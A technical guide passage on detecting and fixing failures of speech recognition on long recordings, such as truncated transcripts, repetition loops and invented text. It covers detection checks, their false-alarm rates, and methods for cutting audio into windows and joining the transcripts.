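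New model weights are an obvious reason to repeat the test, but changes to the software can matter just as much. While a speech LLM writes a transcript, it keeps intermediate results for every audio position in memory. Ten minutes of audio takes up 7,500 to 15,000 positions, so operators have good reason to compress them. Yao and colleagues measured what one method, which merges neighbouring audio tokens, did to Voxtral-mini-3b on the cleaner part of LibriSpeech-Long:

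| Share of audio tokens kept | WER |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6.8% |
| 80% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 10.0% |
| 40% | 67.1% |
| 20% | 111.6% |

The model weights were the same in every row, so the results show that a setting meant to save memory can make a working system useless. Before scoring, the researchers cut each transcript to at most 1.2 times the length of the reference, so the WER of any runaway transcripts was higher than reported. They didn't run the same comparison on short clips, so it isn't clear how much of the damage is specific to long audio.

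The full test is worth repeating after any change to the weights, transcription library, serving software, numerical precision, batch size or decoding settings. For minor updates, a quicker alternative is to test a fixed set of 30 recordings at 28, 32 and 120 seconds and at the longest production length. This will probably reveal a failure that affects at least one clip in ten, but it can easily miss a rarer one. Customers of a hosted service should run this short version on a schedule, together with the known-sentence test, because the provider may change the model or its settings without telling them.

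## Detecting a failed transcript when there is no reference

The tests described so far need a correct transcript to compare with the output. Recordings from daily use don't come with one, so an operator has to look for signs of failure in the text, the audio and the model's scores. Each check measures one of these signs and raises an alert when the measurement crosses a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms.

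### Repeated text

Compression software stores a repeated passage as a short reference to an earlier copy, so a transcript full of repeats shrinks much more than ordinary text. Whisper's method for long recordings uses this to find repetition loops:

compression ratio = size of the text in bytes / size after compression

Radford and colleagues treat a window's text as suspect if its compression ratio is above 2.4. Suppose the looping window in the 45-second clip contains 60 correct words followed by "in the kitchen" 120 times, about 2,130 bytes in total. If the correct words compress to 220 bytes and the loop adds another 20, the ratio is about 9, far above the threshold.

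The check can miss shorter loops. After the same 60 correct words, "in the kitchen" has to repeat roughly 15 times to reach the threshold of 2.4, so ten repeats would go undetected. The threshold also suits only short stretches of text. In longer text, the compression software has more earlier material to refer to, and an hour of ordinary speech may come close to 2.4 without any loop. The check should therefore run on each window separately.

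Counting repeated phrases is a more direct way to detect a failed transcript. *CAST* (Mishra, Bolla and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Warner Bros. Discovery began using in August 2026 to caption television programmes. It transcribes speech with Whisper large-v3, then searches each segment for any phrase of up to 15 words that occurs at least six times in a row. The threshold is six so that a speaker who says "no no no" doesn't trigger an alert. Runs that reach the threshold must also meet a further condition, such as starting after the first fifth of the transcript or making up at least 70% of its words. A separate rule looks for any single character that occurs five or more times in a row.

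These rules flagged 55 of 9,001 segments (0.61%) from 100 programmes, or slightly less than one per hour of audio. Nobody checked by hand which segments contained loops, so the numbers of missed loops and false alarms are unknown.

Which loops a rule catches depends on the unit it counts. Zolkepli's rule, which flags six identical tokens in a row, would miss a loop of "in the kitchen" because no token immediately follows itself. The CAST rules would catch that loop but miss a repeated 20-word sentence or a loop whose wording changes slightly each time. No rule of this kind can distinguish a loop from real repetition, such as the chorus of a song.

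Repetition checks also can't detect invented text that doesn't repeat. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Whisper large-v3 output words for 121,378 clips without speech, and only 9.1% of those transcripts contained loops.

### Why wrong text can get a high confidence score

At each step the decoder gives its chosen token a probability. The usual confidence score is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities over all n tokens:

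average log probability = [log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(token n)] / n

Whisper's method flags a window if the average log probability of its tokens is below −1, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 37%. This can catch garbled transcripts of noisy or unclear speech, where the model has several poor candidates at each step.

The average log probability is much less useful for detecting failures on long audio. Suppose the model stops after 14 correct words, or about 18 tokens. If those tokens have an average log probability of −0.2 and the end token has a probability of only 30%, the overall average is −0.25, well above the threshold. This score reflects the words in the transcript and contains no information about the 98 missing words.

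A loop can even raise the average log probability, because each repeat makes the next one more likely. Tokens in a loop may average about −0.05. In the example, 80 normal tokens at −0.2 and 360 looping tokens at −0.05 give an average of −0.08, so a mostly useless transcript scores better than a correct one.

Fluent invented text can go undetected for a similar reason, because the probability of each token depends on the earlier text as well as the audio. Once the decoder has written "thanks for", the word "watching" is very likely whatever the speaker said. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) note in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that invented text often gets a high average log probability.

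Whisper's silence filter often fails on noise and everyday sounds. It discards a window's text only if the average log probability is below −1 and the probability of a special "no speech" token is above 0.6. In a test on 26,963 clips from collections of such sounds, the filter let through 87% with large-v3 and 73% with the small model, even though large-v3 is the better recogniser.

Other evidence is more favourable to the confidence score. When Jeffries and colleagues used Whisper's transcripts to train Moonshine, they noticed that most of the invented ones had an average log probability below a predictable value, and they discarded every transcript below it. They don't give the value, which could be well above Whisper's default of −1. Their filter used the average alone, whereas Whisper's silence filter also requires a high no-speech probability. An operator may therefore get better results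 by choosing a threshold from the scores of real recordings than by keeping the default.

A list of known invented phrases can catch some of the text that passes the confidence check. In the study of non-speech audio, ten outputs made up more than half of everything Whisper invented. The most common was "thank you", at 25%, but the study's list omits it because people say it so often. The list contains phrases that occurred more than four times and that a separate language model rated as unusual in English, such as "thanks for watching".

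The researchers then removed loops and listed phrases from transcripts of speech mixed with other sounds. The rate of detected inventions fell from 21.3% to zero, but this was inevitable because they used the same rules to detect inventions and to remove them. WER is better evidence that the method removed much of the false text, since it fell from 104.8% to 17.1% in clips where the sounds didn't overlap the speech. But many errors remained, because the speech came from clips that Whisper had transcribed correctly before the researchers added the sounds.

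### Too few or too many words

People speak at a fairly predictable pace, so the number of words in a transcript should roughly match the amount of speech:

speaking rate = words in the transcript / seconds of speech in the recording

The speaker in the 45-second clip says about 2.5 words a second. A simple rule might flag any transcript with fewer than 1 or more than 5 words a second. The early stop gives 0.3 and the loop 9.3, so the rule flags both. The truncated transcript has 75 words, or 1.7 a second, so the rule does not flag it.

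A minimum of one word a second is a poor test for truncation at 30 seconds. If someone speaks at 2.5 words a second, the truncated transcript has about 75 words, so the rate falls below 1 only when the recording is longer than about 75 seconds. A minimum of 1.8 would catch a 45-second clip but not a 35-second one, whose rate is 2.1. It would also raise false alarms for slow speakers, including many people with aphasia. It is better to compare each window with the same speaker's usual pace than to use one minimum for everyone.

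The word rate should be calculated per second of speech, because long pauses lower the number of words per second of recording even when the transcript is correct. A voice activity detector (VAD), a separate program that marks which parts of a recording contain speech, can provide the speech duration.

Moonshine has a similar limit of six output tokens per second of audio. The 45-second clip needs about 146 tokens, or 3.2 a second, so the limit leaves plenty of room for a faster speaker. A program that also raised an alert whenever the decoder reached the limit would reveal cuts that otherwise go unnoticed.

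A model can also estimate from the audio how long the transcript should be. Keung, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Attentional Speech Recognition Models Misbehave on Out-of-Domain Utterances*, trained an encoder-decoder recogniser on audiobooks and ran it on 39,323 clips of everyday British conversation, each containing 5 to 15 words and lasting at most 15 seconds. The recogniser output at least 200 characters for 170 of the clips, and more than 600 for some.

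Their length predictor adds up a small amount for every frame of audio. The amount can be zero but never negative, and the total, Λ, is the expected number of tokens. The predictor treats the true number, N, as following a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts:

P(N = n) = Λⁿ e^(−Λ) / n!

On the clean audiobook test set, its predictions were off by 2.7 tokens on average. The researchers then cut every transcript at a chosen multiple of the predicted length:

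| Cut at this multiple of the prediction | Overlong transcripts left | WER on audiobooks |
|---|---|---|
| No cut | 170 | 4.7% |
| 1.3 | 10 | 4.7% |
| 1.2 | 7 | 5.6% |
| 1.1 | 7 | 7.4% |
| 1.0 | 4 | 11.4% |

A limit of 1.3 removed almost all the overlong transcripts without harming the ordinary ones. Tighter limits cut off correct words, because the predicted length is sometimes too low. Changing how beam search scores long candidates left 11 overlong transcripts but raised WER to 6.7%, so the length predictor was the better method.

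Cutting the text shortens a loop but doesn't recover the missing speech, so an alert is more useful here. For the 45-second clip, a limit of 1.3 allows about 190 tokens. The transcript would still contain 80 correct tokens and 110 tokens of loop, and it would be missing the speaker's last 52 words.

The same predictor could raise an alert when a transcript is too short. The truncated transcript has about 67% of the predicted tokens and the early stop about 12%, so a lower limit of 70% would catch both if the prediction were accurate. Keung and colleagues didn't test a lower limit, and they don't report how the predictor's accuracy changes with the length of the audio. The predictor is a neural network, so it could fail on recordings much longer than its training clips for the same reasons as a recogniser. Running it on short windows and adding up the predicted token counts would probably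 be safer.

### Speech that no text accounts for

Word counts are a rough measure because pace varies. Timestamps allow a more exact check of whether the transcript accounts for all the speech:

speech coverage = detected speech time inside the transcript's time spans / all detected speech time

If the 45-second clip contains continuous speech and the transcript's last timestamp is at 30 seconds, coverage is 30/45, or 67%. In the early-stop example, the transcript ends at about 5.6 seconds, so coverage is about 12%. An operator might set an alert for coverage below 90%, which leaves some room for disagreement about where words begin and end.

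In longer recordings, the percentage can hide a serious gap. Fifteen missing seconds are only 0.4% of an hour of speech. A second rule should raise an alert for any stretch of uncovered speech longer than, say, three seconds. This rule also detects a skipped passage in the middle and missing words at the start, which word counts usually fail to detect.

The VAD has to process the original file. If it receives the audio after the software has truncated it, the speech total and the transcript will both cover only the first 30 seconds. Coverage will then be 100%, and the check will miss the truncation, which is the failure it otherwise detects best.

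If the voice activity detector misses quiet speech under music, the transcript can omit that speech without triggering an alert. If it marks laughter or singing as speech, a correct transcript may appear to have a gap.

Timestamps are another weak point because Whisper's decoder generates them as tokens. If it writes 14 words and timestamps them from 0 to 30 seconds, the check counts all 30 seconds as covered. A forced aligner times each word independently of the decoder, but it must also assign times to words that nobody said. The study of non-speech audio suggests looking for signs of a bad fit, such as speech sounds with a low probability or an implausible duration.

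The CAST system applies this idea to the last word of a segment. If the text ends too early, an aligner may stretch the last word over the speech that follows. The system calculates

r = (end of last word − start of last word) / length of the segment

and treats a value above 0.30 as a sign that words are missing. In the truncated 45-second clip, a last word stretched over the final 15 seconds gives r = 0.33, just enough for an alert. For the early stop, r is about 0.87. In a 40-second clip truncated at 30 seconds it would be only 0.25, so the rule would miss the cut. It also depends on the aligner. One that leaves the extra audio unassigned won't stretch the word, but then the coverage check can find the gap.

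### Comparing two transcripts

Unrelated text can have a normal length, no repeats, high confidence and plausible timestamps. To catch it, a program needs another source of information about what the speaker said, and a second transcript is the most practical one. The program aligns the two transcripts as it would for WER and calculates

disagreement = word changes needed to turn one into the other / words in the longer transcript

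Dividing by the length of the longer transcript keeps the result between 0 and 100%. If the second transcript of the 45-second clip is correct, disagreement is 33% for truncation, 88% for the early stop, 86% for the loop and close to 100% for unrelated text.

Two good transcripts also differ, by up to about 10% of the words if each system gets 5% wrong in different places. The normal level could be several times higher on noisy conversation, so the threshold has to come from recordings of the same kind. A second check can be for long runs of words that occur in only one transcript. The truncated clip's transcript lacks 37 words in a row, whereas ordinary errors are more scattered.

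Jeffries and colleagues used this kind of check to clean Moonshine's training data. They compared web captions with Whisper's transcripts of the same audio and discarded the captions that differed too much. They don't give their threshold or say how many bad captions the check missed.

The second transcript is useful only if it is unlikely to fail in the same way as the first. If the same model transcribes the whole clip again and always chooses the most probable token, it will normally produce the same text. Koenecke and colleagues' comparison of two Whisper runs had a milder form of this problem.

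Decoding the clip again in windows shorter than the training length is better because it removes the suspected cause. Two or three windows would be enough for the 45-second clip. The windows need to overlap slightly or be cut at a pause, or the second transcript will have its own errors at the joins. Both transcripts still come from the same model, so they can contain the same invented phrase over a stretch of music.

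A different model can help with that, if it really is different. Qwen2-Audio would be a poor partner for Whisper large-v3 because, as Glazer and colleagues explain, it uses that model's encoder without changes. A frame-by-frame recogniser shares less with Whisper. Keung and colleagues ran several models trained on the same audiobooks over their conversation clips and counted transcripts of at least 200 characters:

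| Model | Overlong transcripts among 39,323 |
|---|---|
| Their encoder-decoder model | 170 |
| A transformer encoder-decoder from another group | 95 |
| A CTC model with a transformer encoder | 34 |
| An older frame-by-frame design | 0 |

The older design combines a neural network with a hidden Markov model, which moves through the sounds of each word in a fixed order. It was slightly less accurate than the paper's own model on clean audiobooks, with a WER of 5.5% against 4.7%, but it never produced an overlong transcript. A second recogniser can reveal a large failure even if it is less accurate than the first. The count for the CTC model shows that frame-by-frame designs aren't completely safe either.

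Transcribing everything twice can double the computation. Disagreement between the two transcripts also doesn't show which one is wrong, so it is a reason to examine them more closely rather than switch automatically to the second.

### Signals inside the model

While a model transcribes, its layers produce vectors of numbers called hidden states. Researchers have trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict failures from these vectors. A probe adds very little computing time, but it needs access to the model's internals, which hosted services don't provide. Three recent studies report signals of failure in Whisper's hidden states, but none tested them on speech longer than the training length.

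Of the three studies, only the one by Glazer and colleagues tried to separate good transcripts of speech from bad ones. They trained a probe on the decoder's hidden state at the end token to distinguish clips with a WER of zero from the 200 clips with the highest WER. At the best layer, the probe was correct for 93.4% of clips from LibriSpeech audiobooks and 88.1% from Common Voice. For Qwen2-Audio, the figures were 70.2% and 83.6%. The zero-WER and high-WER groups had the same distribution of text lengths, so the probe couldn't use length as a clue.

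This task is easier than the one an operator faces, because it leaves out the many clips with one or two errors. It also isn't quite a test of catastrophic failure, so the probe may have learned to recognise ordinary mistakes. Aparin and colleagues measured a WER of 2.1% for Whisper large-v3 on the same 2,620 audiobook clips. If the 200 worst clips were of typical length and contained all the errors, their WER would still be only about 28%.

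The probe reads the decoder's hidden state at the end token, which creates two further problems for long audio. If the decoder loops until it reaches the output cap, it never produces an end token, so the probe has nothing to measure. If the software has truncated the clip, the decoder has correctly transcribed everything it received, so its hidden state may look normal.

The same researchers also trained a probe to separate speech from other sounds when Whisper had written words for both. It reached 100% accuracy in many layers on 800 clips. The probe could help detect text invented over silence or noise, but the 45-second clip contains speech throughout.

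Aparin and colleagues instead used the encoder's hidden states and tested detection only on non-speech audio. Their classifiers predicted which clips would pass Whisper's silence filter. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen clip that passes the filter gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clip that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. On the full test set, the AUC averaged over all encoder layers was between 0.74 and 0.80, depending on model size and the form of the hidden states. That is better than chance but too weak to use as the only check.

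A third study, *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, changes the decoder's hidden states so that the "no speech" probability rises for non-speech audio. Making this change only for suspicious clips reduced the share of everyday sounds for which large-v3 produced text from 44.3% to 8.4%. However, the system also rejected between 0.41% and 10% of real speech clips, depending on the model and test set. These were short audiobook clips, so the rate for long recordings is unknown.

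### The checks applied to the 45-second clip

The table shows the checks applied to the four failures. It includes a second, longer example of unrelated text because the first is short enough to detect by its length alone.

| Transcript | Word rate (alert below 1 or above 5) | Repetition | Average log probability | Speech coverage | Second decoding in short windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation, 75 words | 1.7, no alert | no alert | probably no alert | 67%, alert | alert |
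| Early stop, 14 words | 0.3, alert | no alert | probably no alert | 12%, alert | alert |
| Loop, 420 words | 9.3, alert | alert | probably no alert | depends on timestamps | alert |
| Unrelated text, 30 words | 0.7, alert | no alert | may miss it | may miss it | alert |
| Unrelated text, 110 words | 2.4, no alert | no alert | may miss it | may miss it | alert |

The speech coverage entries for early stops and truncation assume accurate timestamps. The last column assumes that the short windows produce a good transcript, which is likely but not certain for clear speech.

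Word rate and repetition, the two checks that take the least compute, use only the text and the amount of speech. Together they detect problems in three of the five transcripts. Speech coverage also detects truncation, and only the second decoding is likely to detect unrelated text of normal length. Average log probability adds little in these examples, but it is worth recording because it takes almost no compute and may reveal poor audio.

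For a real system, the thresholds should come from labelled recordings, such as those used to test the model at increasing lengths. An operator can also create failures, for example by deleting the last third of some correct transcripts, and count how many trigger an alert. The operator then needs to test the thresholds on recordings that were not used to choose them, or the detection rate will look too high.

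### Most alerts may be false

A detector with good figures can still be wrong most of the time if failures are rare. Take 1,000 clips, of which 1% fail. The detector catches 90% of the failures and raises false alarms for 2% of the good transcripts:

true alerts = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alarms = 990 × 0.02 = 19.8, or about 20

Only 9 of about 29 alerts (31%) are correct, and one failed transcript gets no alert. This may still be a very good result for the operator, who can find nine of the ten failures by checking 29 clips instead of 1,000. Deleting the 29 transcripts automatically would be a mistake, because about 20 of them haven't failed.

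The share of correct alerts depends heavily on the failure rate. If 20% of the clips failed, the same detector would raise 180 true alerts and 16 false ones, so 92% of its alerts would be correct. Real failure rates can vary this much with the type of recording. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* added other sounds to clips of about ten seconds of speech. Its rules for loops and known phrases flagged 0.3% of the files with one second of added sound and 44.5% of those with 30 seconds. So an operator should count true and false alerts separately for each duration bucket and type of audio.

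When failures are rare, most of a probe's alarms can also be false. If the probe tested by Glazer and colleagues kept its 93.4% accuracy on both good and bad transcripts, it would find about 9 of the 10 failures among 1,000 clips but also flag about 65 good transcripts.

If any one of five checks can raise an alert, and each has an independent false alarm rate of 2%, about 9.6% of good transcripts will trigger at least one, which is 95 false alarms in the example. Requiring all five to agree would prevent most false alarms but would also miss almost every failure, because different failures trigger different checks, as the table shows.

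In *Role-Guided Speaker Deletion Verification in Clinical Psychiatry Speech Recordings*, Colonel, Katzman and colleagues (2026) searched 48 interviews for speech that should have been deleted. This task differs from finding failed transcripts, but it also involves searching long recordings for rare mistakes. The best single detector found 62% of the missed deletions. Accepting an alert from any of 14 detectors raised this to 87%, with 33% of the alerts correct. Requiring at least 8 of 16 detectors to agree did worse on both measures, at 59% and 22%. The researchers suggest using a sensitive combination first and then having people review the alerts.

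A second decoding can serve as an automatic step in between. In the example, transcribing the 29 flagged clips again means processing about 22 minutes of audio, compared with 12.5 hours for all 1,000. If this second check also has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2%, and its errors are independent of the first check's, about eight true alerts and fewer than one false alarm remain. However, clips that the first check doesn't flag never get a second decoding. Most transcripts that are fluent but unrelated to the audio would be missed this way, so the operator should also decode a random sample of unflagged clips again.

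### What to do after an alert

The first step is to compare the length of the original file with the amount of audio that reached the model. If the software truncated the clip, retrying with the same preprocessing will lose the same audio, so the operator has to fix the preprocessing or split the recording.

For loops and low confidence, Whisper's own method decodes the window again at a higher temperature. Temperature, T, changes how the software turns the decoder's scores into probabilities:

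probability of token i = exp(score i / T) / [exp(score 1 / T) + exp(score 2 / T) + …]

At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score. At higher temperatures it samples at random, and lower-scoring tokens are chosen more often as the temperature rises. Suppose each token that continues a loop scores 3 points higher than the only alternative. At a temperature of 0.2, the chance of choosing the alternative is less than one in a million. At 1.0 it is about 5%, and the chance that the next 20 tokens all continue the loop falls to 38%.

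Radford and colleagues start at a temperature of zero and raise it in steps of 0.2, up to 1.0, as long as the compression ratio is above 2.4 or the average log probability is below −1. In their tests, adding these retries to beam search did not change the WER on any of the seven sets of long recordings. They don't describe what to do with a window that still fails at 1.0, so a program should record the failure and not treat the last attempt as a success.

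Retries also miss most early stops, because they usually pass both checks. The random choices made in a retry can introduce new errors, and a retry can pass the checks and still be wrong. Some serving software, apparently including vLLM, doesn't retry at all.

Beam search is not a reliable substitute. Radford and colleagues use it because they saw more loops when the software always picked the most probable token. But in the study of non-speech audio, increasing the number of candidates from one to five raised the share of flagged files from 19.5% to 28.2% when the added sounds didn't overlap the speech. About 15% of all files contained loops in both cases, and the increase came from files with known invented phrases.

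The CAST system handles loops more thoroughly. It first decodes the whole flagged segment again with Whisper's series of temperatures, which produced text that passed the repetition check for 37 of the 55 flagged segments. For the other 18, the system searched for a place to split the audio.

The system estimates when the loop began, rounds this to a whole second, and transcribes the audio before and after that point separately. If either part still contains a loop, the system tries other split points, moving back from the end of the segment one second at a time. It accepts the first split that leaves no loop in either part. If only a final second of audio still causes a loop, it keeps the good text before that second. If none of this works, it keeps the original transcript, which happened in three cases.

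In the 45-second example, the loop starts after 60 words, about 24 seconds in. The first split would produce pieces of 24 and 21 seconds, both within the training length. This could fix the loop even if the model can't handle the full clip.

The search can take a lot of computation. The 18 segments needed 156 attempts in total, with a median of seven. The worst case was a 95-second segment that needed 29 attempts, or about 46 minutes of transcribed audio. An operator can limit the number of attempts and send unresolved segments to a person.

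Mishra and colleagues didn't test the system with repair switched off. They count a repair as successful when the new text passes the repetition check, so a half that stops early or contains unrelated text could count as repaired. Running the word-rate and coverage checks on the new text would catch some of these cases.

The system treats missing final words differently. When the last word takes up more than 30% of a segment, it adds 50 milliseconds of silence to the end and decodes again, then tries 100 milliseconds if necessary. It accepts a new transcript only if the last word's share falls below 30%. This could plausibly recover the last few words of a short segment, but there is no evidence that it can restore a long passage lost when the model stops early. Decoding again in short windows makes more sense for those passages.

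If no automatic repair works, the transcript should go to a person with a visible warning and the times of the suspicious section. Keeping the original text, as the CAST system does, avoids losing correct words, but without a warning the loop remains a silent failure. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* also recommends keeping uncertain segments for retranscription or human review, because discarding them would sometimes remove real speech.

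The times in an alert matter because full review is slow. Professional captioners needed an average of 222 minutes to edit the CAST system's output for one hour of programme, although that included ordinary corrections as well as failures. Missing speech is especially slow to find, because a reviewer can often spot false text by reading but has to listen to the recording to notice missing words. For the truncated 45-second clip, an alert that marks the last 15 seconds lets the reviewer go straight to the missing speech.

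## Transcribing long recordings in short pieces

Decoding a failed clip again in short windows can recover the missing speech, and many systems use short windows from the start. The 45-second clip needs only two windows. The model transcribes each window separately, so it never processes more audio at once than it did in training, and the software then joins the transcripts.

### What the software has to decide

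Cutting a recording every 30 seconds requires no analysis of the audio, but a cut can land in the middle of a word, and then neither piece may contain enough of the word for the model to recognise it. Cutting at pauses avoids this if the speaker pauses often enough.

Window length is a compromise. Short windows stay well within the training length, but they give the model little context and create more edges, where it tends to make more errors. Windows longer than the training length bring back the failures that cutting was meant to prevent.

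Windows can also overlap, so that a word at the edge of one window lies further inside the next. The software then has to remove the duplicated words when it joins the transcripts, instead of just putting one after another.

The last choice is whether to give the model the text of the previous window as context. This can help with names and style, but it can also carry an error into later windows. The software must also transcribe the windows in order instead of processing many at once.

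Window length and overlap determine most of the cost. For a recording of T seconds, cut into windows of L seconds that overlap by V seconds,

number of windows = 1 + (T − L) / (L − V), rounded up

A ten-minute recording gives these figures, counting the last window at full length:

| Window | Overlap | Number of windows | Audio to decode | Audio with Whisper's padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | none | 20 | 600 s | 600 s |
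| 30 s | 15 s | 39 | 1,170 s | 1,170 s |
| 16 s | 2 s | 43 | 688 s | 1,290 s |
| 8 s | 4 s | 149 | 1,192 s | 4,470 s |

An overlap of half a window nearly doubles the amount of audio processed, while two seconds of overlap on 16-second windows adds 15%. The last column matters for Whisper because its software pads every window to 30 seconds, so its encoder does more work for the 43 short windows than for the 39 long ones, although its decoder generates far less text.

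### Moving the window by the model's timestamps

In Whisper's own method, the model's output determines where the next window begins. In the 45-second clip, the first window covers the first 30 seconds. The model writes the text as a series of captions, each between a start time and an end time given to the nearest 20 milliseconds.

Suppose a sentence starts at 27.4 seconds and continues past the end of the window. In training, the model learned to write only the start time of such a sentence, not its text. The software starts the second window at that time, so the model receives the whole sentence. If all the timestamps are right, this method cuts no word in half and leaves no duplicates to remove.

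A wrong timestamp can lose or repeat speech. If the model writes 29.4 instead of 27.4, the second window starts two seconds late and about five words disappear. If it writes 22.4, the second window covers five seconds that the first has already transcribed, and about 12 words may appear twice. The model can lose more speech by stopping early. If it writes 14 words and then an end time of 30 seconds, the software moves on without transcribing the remaining 24 seconds. Bain, Huh and colleagues (2023) warn in *WhisperX* that inaccurate timestamps can also make errors accumulate from one window to the next.

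Some newer systems don't rely on the decoder for timestamps. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder-decoder model that gets its timestamps from a forced aligner, which uses a separate CTC model.

Radford and colleagues added several rules to make Whisper's method more reliable, and in 2022 they measured each rule's effect on seven sets of long recordings. The table shows the average WER and the WER on one of these sets, Meanwhile, which consists of segments from a late-night television show with many uncommon words. Each row keeps the rules from the rows above it.

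| Rules | Average WER | WER on Meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 11.0% | 5.16% |
| Beam search with five candidates | 10.6% | 5.71% |
| Retries at higher temperatures | 10.6% | 5.71% |
| Silence filter | 10.2% | 4.61% |
| Text of the previous window as context | 10.0% | 6.16% |
| First timestamp within the first second | 10.0% | 5.26% |

Every row uses windows, so the table shows the effect of the rules but not the benefit of windowing. Together the rules removed about one error in eleven. The retries changed nothing, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that beam search and retries are both crucial for long audio. Retries may still correct an occasional window without changing an average, but this experiment provides no evidence that they do.

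Giving the model its earlier text reduced WER on five of the seven sets, by up to 1.3 points, but raised it by a third on the Meanwhile set. The researchers pass the text on only if the model wrote it at a temperature below 0.5, because later retries use higher temperatures and produce more random text. This rule doesn't keep fluent mistakes from being passed on, because the model usually writes them at a temperature of zero.

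Radford and colleagues added the rule about the first timestamp because the model sometimes ignored the first few words of a window. The rule reversed much of the earlier rise in WER on Meanwhile but raised WER from 18.1% to 19.1% on a set of interviews, and average WER stayed the same. Even with all the rules, they saw repetition loops, unrelated text, and windows missing their first or last words.

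### Joining overlapping windows

In Google's 2019 comparison, Chiu and colleagues used windows that overlap by half, so the model transcribes every moment of the recording twice. With 16-second windows, the first covers 0 to 16 seconds, the second 8 to 24, and the third 16 to 32.

The software joins the texts of the odd-numbered windows into one complete transcript and those of the even-numbered windows into a second, nearly complete one. It then aligns the two word by word, much as in a WER calculation, but matches words only if their windows overlap. This prevents it from matching a phrase with the same phrase a minute later.

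Where the two transcripts disagree, the software keeps the word that is further from the edge of its window. If s is the time at which the word starts and S is the time at which its window starts, the word's score is

score = −|s − (S + L/2)|

The highest possible score is zero, for a word exactly in the middle of its window. Suppose the speaker says "kitchen" at 15 seconds. The first window ends at 16 seconds, and the model writes "chicken". The second window is centred at 16 seconds, and the model writes "kitchen". The scores are −7 and −1, so the software keeps "kitchen". The attention models in the study didn't provide times for their words, so the researchers used each word's position in its window's sequence of words instead.

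For comparison, the researchers also tried cutting without overlap, first at silences and then by force wherever a piece was still longer than 16 or 30 seconds:

| Model | Cuts, at most 16 s | Cuts, at most 30 s | Overlapping 8 s windows | Overlapping 16 s windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft attention | 13.3% | 17.1% | 11.7% | 12.0% |
| Monotonic attention | 15.5% | 16.4% | 12.8% | 13.6% |
| Gaussian mixture attention | 13.6% | 14.3% | 11.8% | 12.5% |
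| Transducer | 13.2% | 13.1% | 12.3% | 11.9% |

Soft attention failed on the longer pieces, with a WER of 67.1%, but matched the transducer when it used overlapping windows. Most of the improvement came from keeping the audio short, and overlap lowered the WER by another one to two points. All three attention models did worse on pieces of up to 30 seconds, which can be almost twice the training length of about 17 seconds.

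The transducer's WER rose from 12.0% on the longer pieces to 13.2% with the 16-second limit, which Chiu and colleagues attribute to lost context. But overlapping 16-second windows brought it back to 11.9%, although the model still never received more than 16 seconds at a time. Most of the increase therefore probably came from words near the cuts, which had too little audio on one side, and not from losing access to speech from a minute earlier.

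The joining rule selects words only by their position in each window. If one window fails, a gap or a wrong word near its centre can replace a correct word near the edge of the other window. An operator can guard against this by measuring how much the two transcripts differ before joining them. The overlapping windows already provide the second decoding that the previous section recommends as a check, though it comes from the same model.

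*Distil-Whisper* (Gandhi, von Platen and Rush, 2023), a paper on a smaller version of Whisper, describes a method that takes less computation and uses a small overlap between windows. The software looks for the longest sequence of words that the end of one text shares with the beginning of the next, and writes it once. If one window ends with "smoke was coming from the kitchen when" and the next begins with "from the kitchen when we arrived", the software writes "from the kitchen when" only once. The join becomes unreliable if the model misses the last words of a window, because there may be nothing to match. A phrase that the speaker repeats can also match in the wrong place.

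The windows don't depend on each other, so the computer can process many at once. Gandhi and colleagues report that this is up to nine times as fast as Whisper's sequential method. They found that with parallel processing, choosing the most probable token at each step was reliable enough without beam search or retries.

### Cutting at pauses

Bain and colleagues built WhisperX around a voice activity detector, which scores how likely each moment of the recording is to contain speech. A stretch of speech begins when the score rises above one threshold and ends when it falls below a lower one, so a brief dip doesn't split a sentence.

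If a stretch is longer than 30 seconds, the software cuts it at the moment with the lowest score between 15 and 30 seconds. For example, if someone speaks for 45 seconds without a break, it might cut at 22 seconds, where the speaker takes a breath. The software then merges neighbouring stretches as long as the result, including the pauses, fits into 30 seconds. The two parts of the example clip, 22 and 23 seconds long, stay separate, but three short answers in an interview would probably end up in one window. Merging gives the model more context and saves time.

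Whisper transcribes the windows in parallel, without using earlier text or writing timestamps. A forced aligner based on a phoneme recogniser then finds when each word was spoken. A wrong timestamp can't make this system skip speech, because the detector sets all the windows before transcription starts.

On 11 TED talks, Bain and colleagues compared these settings with Whisper large-v2:

| Method | WER | Speed |
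|---|---|---|
| Whisper's sequential method | 10.52% | 1.0× |
| Cuts at pauses, merged up to 15 s | 9.72% | 7.9× |
| Cuts at pauses, merged up to 30 s | 9.70% | 11.8× |
| Sliding windows in parallel, without the detector | 78.78% | 7.1× |

The absolute figures are hard to compare with other work. Bain and colleagues found a WER of 10.5% for the sequential method, while Radford and colleagues measured about 4% on TED talks with the same version of the model. Insertions make up 7.7 of the 10.5 points, so perhaps the reference transcripts that Bain and colleagues used lack some of the speech. The rows can still be compared with each other, since all of them used the same references.

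The 78.78% WER is not a fair measure of overlapping windows in general. Gandhi and colleagues used overlapping windows for all their long recordings and found them reliable, and the Google study also got good results from overlap. Bain and colleagues blame errors at the window edges, which they say the overlapping method in Hugging Face's software didn't prevent. A fault in the settings or in an early version of the software seems a more likely reason for such a high WER.

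Cutting at pauses also reduced repetition. The number of five-word phrases that occurred more than once in a transcript fell from 221 to 189 on the TED talks and from 131 to 75 on a set of online videos. These counts include some phrases that the speakers really repeated. Skipping the quiet parts probably helped, since Whisper often outputs text when there is no speech.

This method's weakness is that it depends on the detector. If quiet speech never reaches the first threshold, Whisper doesn't receive it, and no later step can recover it. A speech coverage check that uses the same detector will report nothing missing, because it misses the same speech. An operator should run the check with a different detector or with lower thresholds.

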